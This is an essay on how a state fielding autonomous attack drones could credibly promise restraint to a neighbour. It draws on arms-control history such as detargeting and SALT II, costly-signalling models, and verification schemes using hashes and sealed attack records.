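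Engineers might make a software limit slower to remove by putting it in a chip that crews have to replace by hand. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses secure processors that would enforce agreed rules inside military systems, and calls the idea "still quite speculative". It is an open question how to stop the owner from swapping in an unrestricted chip when war comes, and how other states could confirm that the chip is properly built in without learning too much about the weapon. Even a perfect chip would not help if the coastal state had a second, unrestricted fleet, so Patell and Guest would also want checks that no such replacements are being built.

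Inspections would help only briefly, since, as Mittelsteadt notes, the owner could change the software straight after the inspectors left.

### Missiles aimed at the ocean

The US and Russia tried a software limit on their nuclear missiles in 1994. In Moscow that January, Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed that by 30 May they would stop aiming strategic missiles at each other. According to *Mutual Detargeting*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, three of the four American missile types would carry no target. The fourth, the older Minuteman III, had a computer that needed a constant reference point, so the Air Force aimed the missile at open ocean.

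Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, told Congress three years later that the steps were "entirely cosmetic and symbolic". *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (Blair, 1997) reports that the Russian military had put its missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in their memory. The General Staff could re-aim every silo-based missile at the US in ten seconds by sending one order over a computer network. American missiles could return to their Russian targets just as fast. Nobody outside Russia knew for certain what its military had done, because the agreement had no provision for verification.

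This limit was almost worthless by the timing test. The US would have detected a Russian attack only when the missiles took off, long after the ten seconds had passed. Neither government had really hidden this. A Pentagon spokeswoman called detargeting "an important symbolic point" and acknowledged that nobody could actively verify it. Before the missiles were reset, experts quoted in The Independent's *Missiles could still find targets* had pointed out that the aim points were computer codes and quick to reprogram.

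The agreement may have done more to protect against accidents. Blair said that an American missile launched by mistake would now land in the ocean. A Russian one, however, would switch back to its main wartime target at launch. A geofence on the coastal drones could likewise keep a faulty one out of the neighbour's harbour, provided the geofence still works when the drone malfunctions. The neighbour would benefit from that even if it didn't trust the government's stated intentions.

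In 1997 Yeltsin unexpectedly announced that Russia would take the warheads off its missiles aimed at NATO countries. His aides quickly explained that he had meant only that Russia would stop aiming the missiles at those countries (Arms Control Association, *Yeltsin Offers Confusing Detargeting Pledge*, 1997). Removing the warheads would have been a much stronger commitment, because crews would have needed a long time to put hundreds of them back, and satellites might have detected some of the work.

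### Bombers that had to look different

SALT II, which the US and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, dealt with a similar problem by making the limit visible. The treaty capped each side's long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers at a combined 2,400. But the Soviet Union also had 31 Myasishchev tankers, which were refuelling aircraft of the same type as one of its heavy bombers. If the Soviet air force could easily turn them back into bombers, the cap would restrict its bomber force less than it appeared to.

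The negotiators required "functionally related observable differences". The text and agreed statements in FAS's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) define these as visible features that indicate whether an aircraft can do a heavy bomber's job. Each side had to be able to check these features by "national technical means", chiefly satellites. A tanker could be distinguished from a bomber by its lack of a bomb bay, but not by its paint. The Soviet Union was to alter its 31 tankers within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

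The treaty set a weaker rule for bombers already in service. A B-52 without long-range cruise missiles only had to look different from a B-52 with them. The US Air Force gave its missile-carrying B-52Gs a rounded fairing where the wing meets the fuselage. Soviet analysts could then count these bombers, but the lack of a fairing would not have prevented anyone from fitting missiles to a plane.

The treaty also helped with detection. It counted a converted bomber from the moment it left the workshop, and it barred both sides from using deliberate concealment to obstruct each other's monitoring (The American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*).

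Cruise missiles were harder to verify because an observer cannot reliably deduce their range or warhead from their appearance, their test flights or the aircraft that carries them, as the foreword to Huisken's monograph on the negotiations explains. The treaty therefore counted them by type. If either side had flown one missile more than 600 km in a test, every missile of that type counted as long-range. A shorter-range missile was exempt only if it looked different from the long-range type.

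Neither country ratified SALT II, so the six-month period for the tankers never formally began, but both honoured the treaty's terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

Drones would need the stricter of the two bomber rules because autonomy may be only a setting, according to Kallenborn's *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025). A stripe on the wing marking "defensive software" would prove nothing about the software. A wing and fuselage too small to hold enough fuel for the crossing would be evidence, and the neighbour could photograph them. The two governments could also borrow the rule for cruise missiles and agree that if one drone of a type ever flies beyond 60 km, all drones of that type count as long-range. If the coastal state kept its drones within that limit, it would have to use any longer range in a war without having tested it, as with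 the promise about exercises.

### Too weak to deter?

A limit that satisfies the neighbour may leave the coastal state unable to stop an invasion. An honest government that accepted the limit to prevent war would then have made war more likely. Critics raised a similar objection over the weapons for Ukraine. Gustav Gressel, a military analyst, told DW that President Putin took Western restraint as a sign that he could win by waiting. Patell and Guest also warn that if weapons unlock only after an attack, the attacker might keep them locked by deceiving their sensors.

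Limiting the drones' range can make the defence much weaker. An invasion fleet moving at 30 km/h takes five hours to cross the 150 km strait. Drones that can fly the whole way can attack it throughout the crossing, but drones with a 60 km range can attack it only during the last two hours. To make the same number of attacks, the coastal state has to launch two and a half times as many drones per hour. Short-range drones should be cheaper, so the state may be able to afford the extra launchers, but enemy ships could shell those launchers from beyond the drones' range.

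The coastal state might instead plan to remove the limit when it sees an invasion coming. Removal then has to be slow enough for the neighbour to react, but quick enough to finish before the neighbour's fleet arrives. In the example of the missile battery, the neighbour needs 15 days to detect a move and respond, and the move takes 21. If an invasion takes 30 days to prepare and the coastal state notices at once, the battery will be in place with nine days to spare, and the limit suits both sides. If the neighbour can invade after only ten days of visible preparation, no removal time works, because it would have to be longer than 15 days and shorter than ten. The objection is then correct, at least for any weapon that the defence needs.

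A mixed force can ease the problem. The coastal government could keep a few unrestricted missiles and put firm physical limits on its two hundred drones. Patell and Guest say that limited weapons must make up a large enough part of the arsenal, or a rival will worry about the rest. The neighbour has to judge whether the unrestricted missiles could do decisive damage by themselves. It might tolerate twenty missiles if they could sink only a few ships, but not if they could destroy its only naval base.

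Patell and Guest also argue that a limit need not rule out attack completely. It may be enough that a defensive strike would probably succeed and a first strike would probably fail. They call a limit that rules out attack completely a "foreclosure guarantee".

Even a well-chosen limit can make a crisis worse. If the coastal government sees troops gathering across the strait and starts to remove its limits, the neighbour will see a step it has been told to treat as a warning of attack. The troops may have been on an exercise, but their commanders will now have 21 days or less to decide whether to strike first.

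## What makes a promise of restraint believable

A government would say "we will only defend" whether it planned to seize the far side of the strait or stay at home. It gives up nothing by saying so, and it benefits in either case if the neighbour relaxes. Political scientists call such statements cheap talk. One solution is to build limits into the weapons, but some weapons could not stop an invasion if they were firmly limited. For those, the neighbour has to judge the government's aims, and it can learn something from what the government will give up to be believed.

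Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, traces this reasoning to the economist Michael Spence, who argued in 1973 that employers can learn something about job applicants from their education even if it makes nobody more productive. Less able applicants find a course harder, so they are less likely to think it worth the effort.

A promise of restraint has to pass a similar test, which game theorists call a separating condition. An aggressor must lose more by making the promise than it gains from its neighbour's trust. A defender must lose less than it gains, or no honest government will make the promise. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) points out that an honest state need not lose anything, as long as a dishonest one would.

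### How far a signal should change the neighbour's mind

Most real signals don't meet that condition, because some aggressors are willing to send them too. The neighbour can use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to decide how much weight to give such a signal. Suppose the neighbour is initially 50% sure that the coastal government is a defender, and expects 90% of defenders to invite foreign observers to their drone exercises. Out of 100 governments in this position, 50 would be defenders, and 45 of those would send the invitation.

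If 60% of the 50 aggressors would also send the invitation, 30 aggressors would join the 45 defenders who send it. Defenders would then make up 45 of the 75 senders, so the neighbour's belief that it faces a defender should rise to 60%. If only 10% of aggressors would send the invitation, they would add five senders, and the belief should rise to 45 out of 50, or 90%.

belief after the signal = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × share of aggressors who send it)

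Suppose too that the neighbour will stop arming only when it is 80% sure, a sensible threshold if trusting an aggressor would do it four times as much harm as arming against a defender. The neighbour will keep buying drones if 60% of aggressors would send the same invitation, but will stop if only 10% would. The break-even point is 22.5% of aggressors.

Weak signals can add up. Four independent signals, each of which 60% of aggressors would send, would make the neighbour about 84% sure. But the signals are unlikely to be independent, since an aggressor that has already gone to the trouble of faking one has a strong reason to fake the next. The neighbour's starting belief also matters a great deal, and it depends partly on whether the coastal state has kept its past promises. A neighbour that begins only 20% sure will reach 69% after the strong signal, and will keep arming.

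A government's failure to invite observers is also evidence of its intentions. Suppose a government is equally likely to be a defender or an aggressor, and 90% of defenders but only 10% of aggressors would invite observers. A government that doesn't invite them then has only a 10% chance of being a defender. This counts against even an honest government with good military reasons for secrecy. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, argues that because Washington and Beijing develop autonomous weapons in secret, it is difficult to tell whether those weapons are for attack or defence.

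### Four kinds of cost

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break a commitment, usually because voters would punish them. Or they can sink costs by paying up front, as a government does when it mobilises troops.

Quek noticed that these differ in when the state takes a loss and whether that loss depends on what it does afterwards. That allows four combinations, so two were missing from the list. Here they are, with examples from the coastal government's drones.

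| | The state pays whatever it does later | The payment depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Pays now** | Sunk cost: it builds a large range for testing how the drones recognise targets | Reducible cost: it deposits money abroad and gets it back only if the drones never attack first |
| **Pays later** | Installment cost: it funds outside checks on the drones' software every year | Tied hands: the prime minister publicly stakes the government's reputation on keeping the drones on their side of the strait |

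*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives similar examples for AI. It lists public policy statements and votes in international bodies under tying hands, test facilities under sunk costs, and sustained verification of AI systems under installment costs. Its examples of reducible costs include investment in AI models whose workings people can understand. This example suits a promise of restraint less well, because an aggressor also wants weapons it understands and would recover the cost too. A reducible cost can reassure a neighbour only if recovering it depends on peaceful conduct.

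In December 2017 Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults. Each participant read about a country that threatens war over territory and incurs a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were as follows.

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
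|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A promise with a low cost was no more convincing than one with no cost, unless the country could recover the cost by keeping its word. Even a high cost paid in installments was not clearly more convincing than a free statement. A coastal government that makes a low-cost gesture may therefore gain no credibility from it.

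However, the participants were judging a threat, not a promise to hold back. The best evidence on politicians also concerns threats. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) found that both of Fearon's signals influenced members of Israel's parliament as well as the public, but it measured belief in a country's resolve.

### Why spending money may not reassure

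There is good reason to doubt that the results carry over to promises of peace. A state that means to fight usually gains more from a believable threat than a bluffer does, so it will sacrifice more to make one. But a state that falsely promises peace may gain more from being believed than an honest state does.

Patell and Guest work this out in a set of formal models about powerful AI in general, not autonomous weapons. They consider an extreme case in which AI would let the US overwhelm any rival. In their models, a state that will soon have such an advantage first sends a signal of restraint. Its rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, meaning an attack made now for fear of a worse position later. If the rival waits, the state gets its advantage and chooses whether to use it. Using it benefits an aggressive state but not a restrained one.

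Some invented payoffs for the strait illustrate the argument. In a preventive war, each side loses 20. If the neighbour waits and the coastal state attacks, the neighbour loses 50 and an aggressive coastal government gains 30. Peace is worth 0 to both sides.

Suppose the coastal government tries to reassure the neighbour with a sunk cost. The neighbour's trust is worth 20 to a restrained government, which avoids a war. It is worth 50 to an aggressive one, which avoids the war and then gains 30 from its attack. The signal must cost more than 50 to deter an aggressive government from sending it, but a restrained government will not pay more than 20. An aggressive government would also pay any cost that a restrained one would accept, so the neighbour learns nothing from the signal. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

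This result depends on the assumption that both kinds of government would suffer equally from a preventive war. If the aggressor would lose only 5 from such a war and gain only 10 from an attack, the neighbour's trust would be worth 15 to it. A sunk cost of 18 would then distinguish the two kinds of government. Sunk costs may therefore work better in a dispute over a small prize than in Patell and Guest's extreme case, though the range of sunk costs that would work is still narrow.

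Tied hands work differently, because only a government that attacks incurs the penalty. If the penalty is at least 30, even an aggressive government gains nothing by attacking, so it will make the promise so that it can avoid the war, and then keep it. The neighbour never finds out which kind of government it is dealing with, but it doesn't need to know. A refundable deposit of at least 30 has the same effect.

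The signal would expose an aggressor only in the unusual case where that government feared leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because its rival might catch up, more than it feared a preventive war. It would then refuse to make a promise that it could not profitably break.

It is hard to find somebody to impose the penalty. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the US benefited. Yoder reports that in experiments, the public punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all. Allies might object, but a state can ignore them if they depend on it for protection and have no alternative.

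A state's reputation abroad may matter more. According to Patell and Guest, a survey experiment in Takei's *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (2025) supports the view that the risk of damaging this reputation can make assurances credible. But the other side has to recognise what the state stands to lose. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026) raises the possibility that voters would punish their leader but people in the rival country would not realise it. A leader can also use a machine to make backing out harder, for example by automating a nuclear threat, but that commits the state to fighting rather than to restraint.

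### When the state's power or aims change

A penalty that deters the coastal state this year may be too small in ten years, when the state is stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. Suppose the government deposits $1 billion with a neutral country, and its drone fleet later grows large enough to control a shipping route worth $20 billion a year. The threat of losing the deposit would then do little to stop the government from breaking its promise.

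Growing power also makes good behaviour harder to interpret. A weak state has to cooperate whatever it wants, and an ambitious one has an extra reason to, since any sign of ambition might provoke others into stopping its rise. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, which cooperated with US-led international institutions. American observers knew that a hostile China would have done the same to keep its economy growing, so they could not tell from its conduct how it would behave once it was strong.

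The signalling models also treat a government's aims as fixed. But the next government may want something different, and even the same people may want more once they can get it. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem, after the game theorist's word for a player's hidden aims. They show that the rival will wait only if

chance of a turn to aggression ≤ cost of a preventive war / loss from the attack

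With the numbers used above, that limit is 20/50, or 40%. If a peaceful coastal government has a 5% chance of turning aggressive each year, the chance that it will have done so passes 40% in ten years. A neighbour that expects the drone fleet to take more than ten years to build might therefore strike, even though the neighbour is certain that today's government is sincere.

The neighbour will lose confidence much sooner if it is deciding whether to stop arming. If it is 90% sure today, its confidence will fall below the 80% threshold within three years, even if aggressive governments have the same 5% chance each year of turning peaceful.

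A change in a government's aims weakens a penalty for attacking less than it weakens a signal about the government's character. If the penalty is 30, it doesn't much matter who is in office, unless a later government wants the prize enough to accept the penalty. A government can also renew its signals. Patell and Guest suggest that continuous diplomacy can provide some evidence that its aims haven't changed. Installment costs look weak in the models and in Quek's experiment, but they have a similar advantage. If a coastal government pays for outside checks on its software every year, each payment is a new signal, and if its successor cancels the checks, the neighbour gets a warning.

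### Risking machines instead of soldiers

Autonomous weapons can change whether a government is willing to attack without any change in what it wants. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, start from the usual condition for a state to be willing to fight:

chance of winning × value of the prize − cost of the war > 0

Suppose the coastal state has a 60% chance of winning an island it values at 50, so an attack is worth 30 before costs. A war with crewed ships would cost it 40, so it leaves the island alone. If drones cut the cost to 20, the attack becomes worthwhile. The prime minister could truthfully say that the island was not worth a war before the drones arrived, but not afterwards. For this reason, Sterbenz and Trager expect states with autonomous weapons to make more threats over minor disputes, at least against rivals that can't hit back.

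Their main subject is what the other side infers from a deployment of machines. States have long sent soldiers abroad to show that they would fight, often in numbers too small to win. A well-known case, which Sacks mentions, is the brigade that the US sent to West Berlin in 1961. Such a tripwire force works because an attacker would have to kill some of the soldiers, and their government could then hardly stay out of the war. A squadron of drones doesn't work in this way because it puts nobody at risk.

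Sterbenz and Trager find that whether deploying drones makes a threat believable depends on how much damage the other side can do. Against a weak rival, a deployment that risks little is still believable, because carrying out the threat would also risk little. Between states that can do each other great harm, the same deployment shows very little, because a government willing to risk a few machines hasn't shown that it would risk its cities. They therefore expect states to keep putting people in danger when they want a strong opponent to take them seriously.

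They do not discuss promises of restraint, but much of their reasoning applies. Withdrawing ten thousand soldiers from an island is slow, expensive and hard to reverse. Drones can be returned to their hangars at little expense and sent back the same afternoon, so the neighbour should give their withdrawal less weight. The coastal government could keep crews on its forward boats so that launching an attack would put their lives at risk, but it bought the drones to avoid that risk.

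Their argument also implies that the neighbour has a reason not to disarm completely. As long as the neighbour can do serious damage in return, the coastal state would lose a lot in a war however cheap the drones are, so its government has a better reason to keep its promise.

### Taking the option away

Since costs are hard to set high enough, a state might try to make an attack impossible. Patell and Guest describe foreclosure guarantees, which would do this by removing an AI system's dangerous capabilities or by ensuring that it refuses to use them, even when its operator asks. A rival sure of such a guarantee would not need to care about the state's aims or how they might change.

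They regard these guarantees as speculative, with good reason. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. As with the drones' built-in limits, the rival would need to rule out a hidden, unrestricted system. Even a perfectly restrained system might help the state invent an ordinary weapon that it could use without the system's help, or build a successor with no restraint. In the coastal state's case, software that refused to fly a drone across the strait would do little to reassure the rival if the ministry's other software could design a missile for the same attack.

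Patell and Guest think several more modest measures could start soon, though none would be enough by itself. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint. The Pentagon could stop withholding details of AI-derived weapons from most members of the congressional defence and intelligence committees, and could promise to use those weapons only in response to aggression. Some of these steps might backfire, because a new rule about a secret weapon suggests the weapon is coming.

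They also suggest giving Congress more say over first strikes, so that a president who ignored it would suffer more political damage. Such a law would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. A sudden attack by autonomous weapons might not meet that definition, because it could involve no service members and be over in a day.

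One proposal well outside normal policy is for the US to keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the US attacked. This reducible cost could stay in place indefinitely, whereas a government that gets an ordinary deposit back on a fixed date can attack the day after. But an aggressor strong enough to overwhelm its rival might also be able to take the chips back by force.

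Another idea is a system that would automatically disable important American assets, such as military data centres, if it detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest compare it to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm could be disastrous, and a rival would have a strong incentive to cause one. Patell and Guest think the US is very unlikely to accept such measures today.

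### Signals that go astray

A government can give something up to signal restraint and still fail to reassure its neighbour, who may miss the signal or misread it. Sacks imagines a naval blockade by autonomous vessels that will fire on any ship that comes too close. The blockade is most stable when the vessels behave predictably and the approaching fleet knows that they will. If the vessels are reliable but the fleet's commander doesn't know it, he or she has to guess what they will do. The same could happen with a limit on the coastal drones. They might turn back at 60 km, but if the neighbour doesn't know or doesn't believe it, the government has weakened its defences without reassuring anyone.

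CSET notes that private companies lead much of the work on AI and may have their own aims, so their statements can strengthen or contradict a government's message. The coastal government might promise short-range drones while their manufacturer advertises a long-range version for export. A rival may also interpret a company's work as a signal from the state when the state intended none. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the best human players at the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

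It can be hard to tell which of a state's ambitions an action serves. Yoder lists natural resources, regional military power, control of shipping and national identity as possible reasons for China's push to control the South China Sea. The US cares much more about some of these than others, so China has an incentive to name the least alarming one, whether or not it is true. Similarly, a coastal government caught sending drones into disputed waters will say it was protecting its fishermen, which may be true.

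Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* describes research suggesting that national security experts are less forgiving when an AI system makes a fatal mistake than when a person does. They may want to punish a rival for letting a machine decide. If a coastal drone sinks a patrol boat by accident, an apology that blames the software could make things worse.

CSET recommends that governments rehearse costly signals in exercises and in talks with both rivals and allies. By rehearsing, the coastal government would at least learn how its neighbour interprets an invitation to observers before it has to rely on one in a crisis.

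### Enough to prevent a war

These objections are strongest if the neighbour needs to be nearly certain. Patell and Guest reply that a rival will usually be unsure whether it is in danger, so a modest signal may be enough. In the case they consider, the rival may not know whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the US will get one, or whether the US would use it.

The neighbour across the strait might think it 80% likely that the drones could defeat its navy, 80% likely that the coastal state will build enough of them, and 90% likely that the coastal state would then attack. Multiplying these gives a danger of about 58%, well above the 40% at which the neighbour would start a preventive war. If costly signals lower its estimate of the chance of attack from 90% to 60%, the neighbour still thinks the government is more likely than not to attack if it can, but the overall danger falls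 to about 38%, so the neighbour waits.

The neighbour will keep arming, because it would stop only if the danger were no more than 20%. A promise can therefore be enough to prevent a war but too weak to prevent an arms race. The promise may need to last only a few years, until the neighbour has better defences or its own drones.

Yoder likewise concludes that reassurance is harder than making a believable threat but not impossible, and suggests that the observing state can help by hedging. If the neighbour arms moderately whatever the coastal government says, an aggressor gains less by pretending to be peaceful. In the earlier example, an attack was worth 30 to an aggressive government, so the penalty for breaking the promise had to be at least 30. If the neighbour's new defences cut the value of an attack to 12, a penalty of 12 is enough, and voters or allies might be able to impose that.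 The coastal government will probably still object to the new defences, and some of its ministers will want more drones in response.

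## Checking what a weapon's software does and who ordered the attack

The coastal government may find it easier to prove how its drones work than what it intends. Suppose it promises that an officer will order every attack, and invites inspectors to check. They can ask three separate questions: whether AI controls the weapon's firing, whether the software has changed since the last inspection, and whether a person ordered a particular attack.

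What inspectors learn about a weapon's software may not stay true, since technicians can load new software as soon as the inspectors leave. If the software stays the same but has both a manual and an automatic mode, the inspectors still don't know which mode the crew used in a particular attack. Even proof that an officer ordered one attack is no evidence that an officer ordered the next.

Arms inspectors have usually relied on things they could measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two were hard to tell apart from outside, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming from the warheads. No comparable measurement exists for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks,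 but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

### Does AI control the firing?

An inspector could ask to read all of the drone's software. Few militaries would agree, and the reading might not help much, because a neural network's behaviour comes from a huge set of numbers that even its designers can't read like ordinary code. A drone has subsystems for navigation, communication, firing and so on, and Mittelsteadt proposes inspecting only the ones that matter to the promise.

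1. The two governments agree on which parts release the weapon. These parts form a "verification zone", which the inspectors may examine.
2. Everything else, including the operating system, can stay closed as a "quarantine zone". The inspectors assume that it contains AI.
3. The inspectors trace every wire and software channel through which an order can reach the verification zone.
4. If an order to fire can come from the quarantine zone, the drone fails the inspection. If it can come only from the officer, the drone passes.

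The designers could make the third step easier by forcing all orders through one short program at the boundary, which Mittelsteadt calls a verification checkpoint. The checkpoint might accept a target's coordinates from a navigation AI but refuse an order to fire unless the officer sent it. The inspectors would then have a few pages of code to read. They would also have to trace the channel back to the officer's console, since a program there could also send the order.

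This method suits a drone that drops bombs better than one that crashes into its target. For the second kind, steering is most of the attack, and a military would want to keep the steering software closed to inspection. The governments might agree instead that only an officer's command can arm the explosive. Mittelsteadt also warns that existing weapons may be too interconnected to divide in this way, so the method may be usable only in new designs. Opening part of a weapon to inspection also gives hackers a better idea of where to attack it.

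A quicker and less intrusive method is to look for AI chips. These chips do many simple calculations at once, use less precise numbers than ordinary processors and keep memory close to the circuits that need it. If the firing subsystem has no such chip and no connection to one elsewhere, AI probably doesn't control it. But ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly, and Mittelsteadt acknowledges that they may be enough for small drones. Finding an AI chip doesn't prove that AI controls the firing either, because a drone may use one to sharpen the picture it sends to a human pilot. He recommends inspecting chips first to find which weapons need a closer look.

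### Has the software changed?

An inspector who has approved some software needs a way to recognise it later, preferably without keeping a copy. A cryptographic hash function can help by turning a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. Mittelsteadt put the Book of Genesis, 39,808 words in the King James Version, through a common function called SHA-256 and got 64 characters beginning 675d7731. Anyone who puts exactly the same text through the function will get the same hash, but changing a single comma would produce a completely different one.

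A hash identifies the drone's software much as a fingerprint identifies a person, but nobody can practically reconstruct the software from it. The inspectors can therefore take the 64 characters home without taking any military secrets. On the next visit they compute the hash again, and if it differs, somebody has changed the software. They can't tell from the hash whether the change added an illegal attack mode or fixed the battery gauge, so each legitimate update would need a new inspection.

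The comparison is useful only if the inspectors hash the software that the drone runs. A dishonest government could store a clean copy for them to hash while the drone runs something else. Mittelsteadt suggests fitting a device that hashes the code from time to time and broadcasts the result. The neighbour would then have to trust that this device was reading the right part of the drone's memory.

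Hash functions can also fail. The easiest way to cheat with a weak function is to prepare two files together, adjusting both until their hashes match. In 2017 researchers at Google and a Dutch institute did this with two PDF documents and an older function, SHA-1. A government that writes its own drone software could try the same trick with a harmless version and an autonomous one, then show inspectors only the harmless version.

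Mittelsteadt thought in 2021 that the best hash functions were extremely unlikely to be broken, partly because nobody had broken the one that protects Bitcoin despite the money to be made. There is now more reason for caution, because in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether they include any hash functions. They said that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

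A treaty could guard against this by requiring two unrelated hash functions, so that a cheat would have to defeat both. It could also let inspectors change functions when one starts to look weak. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes this ability to switch as a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm. However, somebody could tamper with an inspection device that accepts new software.

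Mittelsteadt also discusses protecting approved code by scrambling it so that it still runs but nobody can understand it. The inspectors could keep a copy of the scrambled code and compare it line by line with the weapon's code on their next visit. But when he wrote, the best scrambling took about a day to undo, according to the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

He also considers monitoring the faint electromagnetic radiation that running electronics give off. A sensor fixed to the drone would first record the patterns that its approved software normally produces, then alert the inspectors to any unfamiliar pattern, without reading any code. But the patterns also change when circuits age or when the drone flies near power lines or a jammer. A drone that encountered real landing craft for the first time might also run parts of its software that it had hardly used before, and set off a false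 alarm when its owner needed the drone.

The coastal government could also unplug the sensor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that when a device only checks a weapon and doesn't control it, the owner can stop the checks and break the promise at any moment. The arrangement might still last if both sides want it and each can do the same in response. If two hundred sensors stopped reporting at once, the neighbour would at least have a warning, though perhaps only minutes before the attack.

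### Did a person order this attack?

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) starts from the premise that nobody can prove that a weapon has no autonomous mode. It therefore proposes checking each attack afterwards for evidence that a person ordered it. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) similarly argues that it may be impractical to verify the absence of autonomous weapons but possible to verify human control.

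Their scheme would need a treaty and an organisation to carry it out. It would work as follows for one of the coastal drones.

1. An officer at a console selects a boat and orders the attack. The console records the video and data on the officer's screen, a camera view of his or her hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the officer and the responsible commander. The codes could be on physical keys, without which the weapon would not work.
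2. The military keeps this record. A device called a "glass box", whose design is open to everyone, computes a hash of the record and adds the time of the order.
3. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the drone. This second box notes when the weapon fires and stores a hash of the drone's own data.
4. Inspectors from the treaty organisation visit periodically. They check that the boxes work and copy the hashes and times, but they don't take the video.
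5. If an attack later looks suspicious, the organisation demands the record. It computes the hash again and compares the result with the one it already holds.

Comparing the two clocks provides a check. If the drone fired at 14:03:07 and the officer's order is timestamped 14:03:09, the order did not cause the attack. If the drone's box contains the hash from the console, the drone and the console were in contact at the time.

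Cryptographers call the third party's copy of the hash a commitment, because it fixes the contents of a record before the inspectors see them. The military has to commit to its account of every attack without knowing which ones the inspectors will ask about. According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), the physicist Richard Garwin proposed in 1990 that NATO and the Soviet Union use commitments to declare their conventional forces in Europe. A short declaration needs a long random number added to it before hashing. Otherwise, if the coastal government committed only to the number of drones at a base, the neighbour could hash every number from 0 to 200 and see which one matched.

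If a thief stole the organisation's database, the times in it would show how often each console attacked and when, which a military at war might not want its enemy to know. Gubrud and Altmann say the thief would get only strings of gibberish, but that is true only of the hashes.

In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) proposes that the organisation wait until a record no longer matters to the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. It would pick some records at random and others in response to suspicions. A military could also send the hashes through a secure channel, so inspectors would not have to collect all of them in person.

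Altmann recognises that a drone that blows itself up will destroy its glass box. Such a drone would send its data to the control station before the attack, and the station would compute and store both hashes. This keeps the record but loses much of the independent check, since all the evidence comes from equipment at the control station. Many of the coastal drones would probably be of this type.

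Jamming creates a dilemma here, as it does for geofences. If the invader cuts the radio link, an honest government must either leave its drones idle or break its promise. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, offers a possible compromise. It would bar an uncrewed weapon that lost contact from choosing new targets, but would still let it attack those an authorised operator had already selected. The coastal officer could assign particular boats to the drones before the jamming began, and the drones could carry the sealed orders.

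Schiff's bill, like the draft defence bill that a Senate committee approved, would require records of how a weapon selected its targets. But the Pentagon would keep the records and no outsider would hold the hashes, so a foreign government would have to trust that nobody had edited the files. Such a law could still help Congress check on its own military.

States are still drafting rules on autonomous weapons, so no treaty organisation exists to hold the hashes. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold them until there is a treaty. The governments on either side of the strait could ask a neutral country to do this, starting with the records of exercises.

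### Drawing records at random

A military may carry out thousands of attacks in a war, so the inspectors can't watch every video. Suppose the coastal government has sealed 1,000 records and 10 are false, meaning that the drone chose its own target and somebody made up the officer's order. The inspectors draw 300 records at random. The probability that the first is genuine is 990 in 1,000. If it is, the probability for the second is 989 in 999, and so on.

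chance of drawing no false record = 990/1000 × 989/999 × … × 691/701 ≈ 3%

The inspectors therefore have about a 97% chance of drawing at least one false record. With 100 records, the chance would be about 65%. The military can't improve its odds by altering the 300 chosen files, because the hashes would no longer match.

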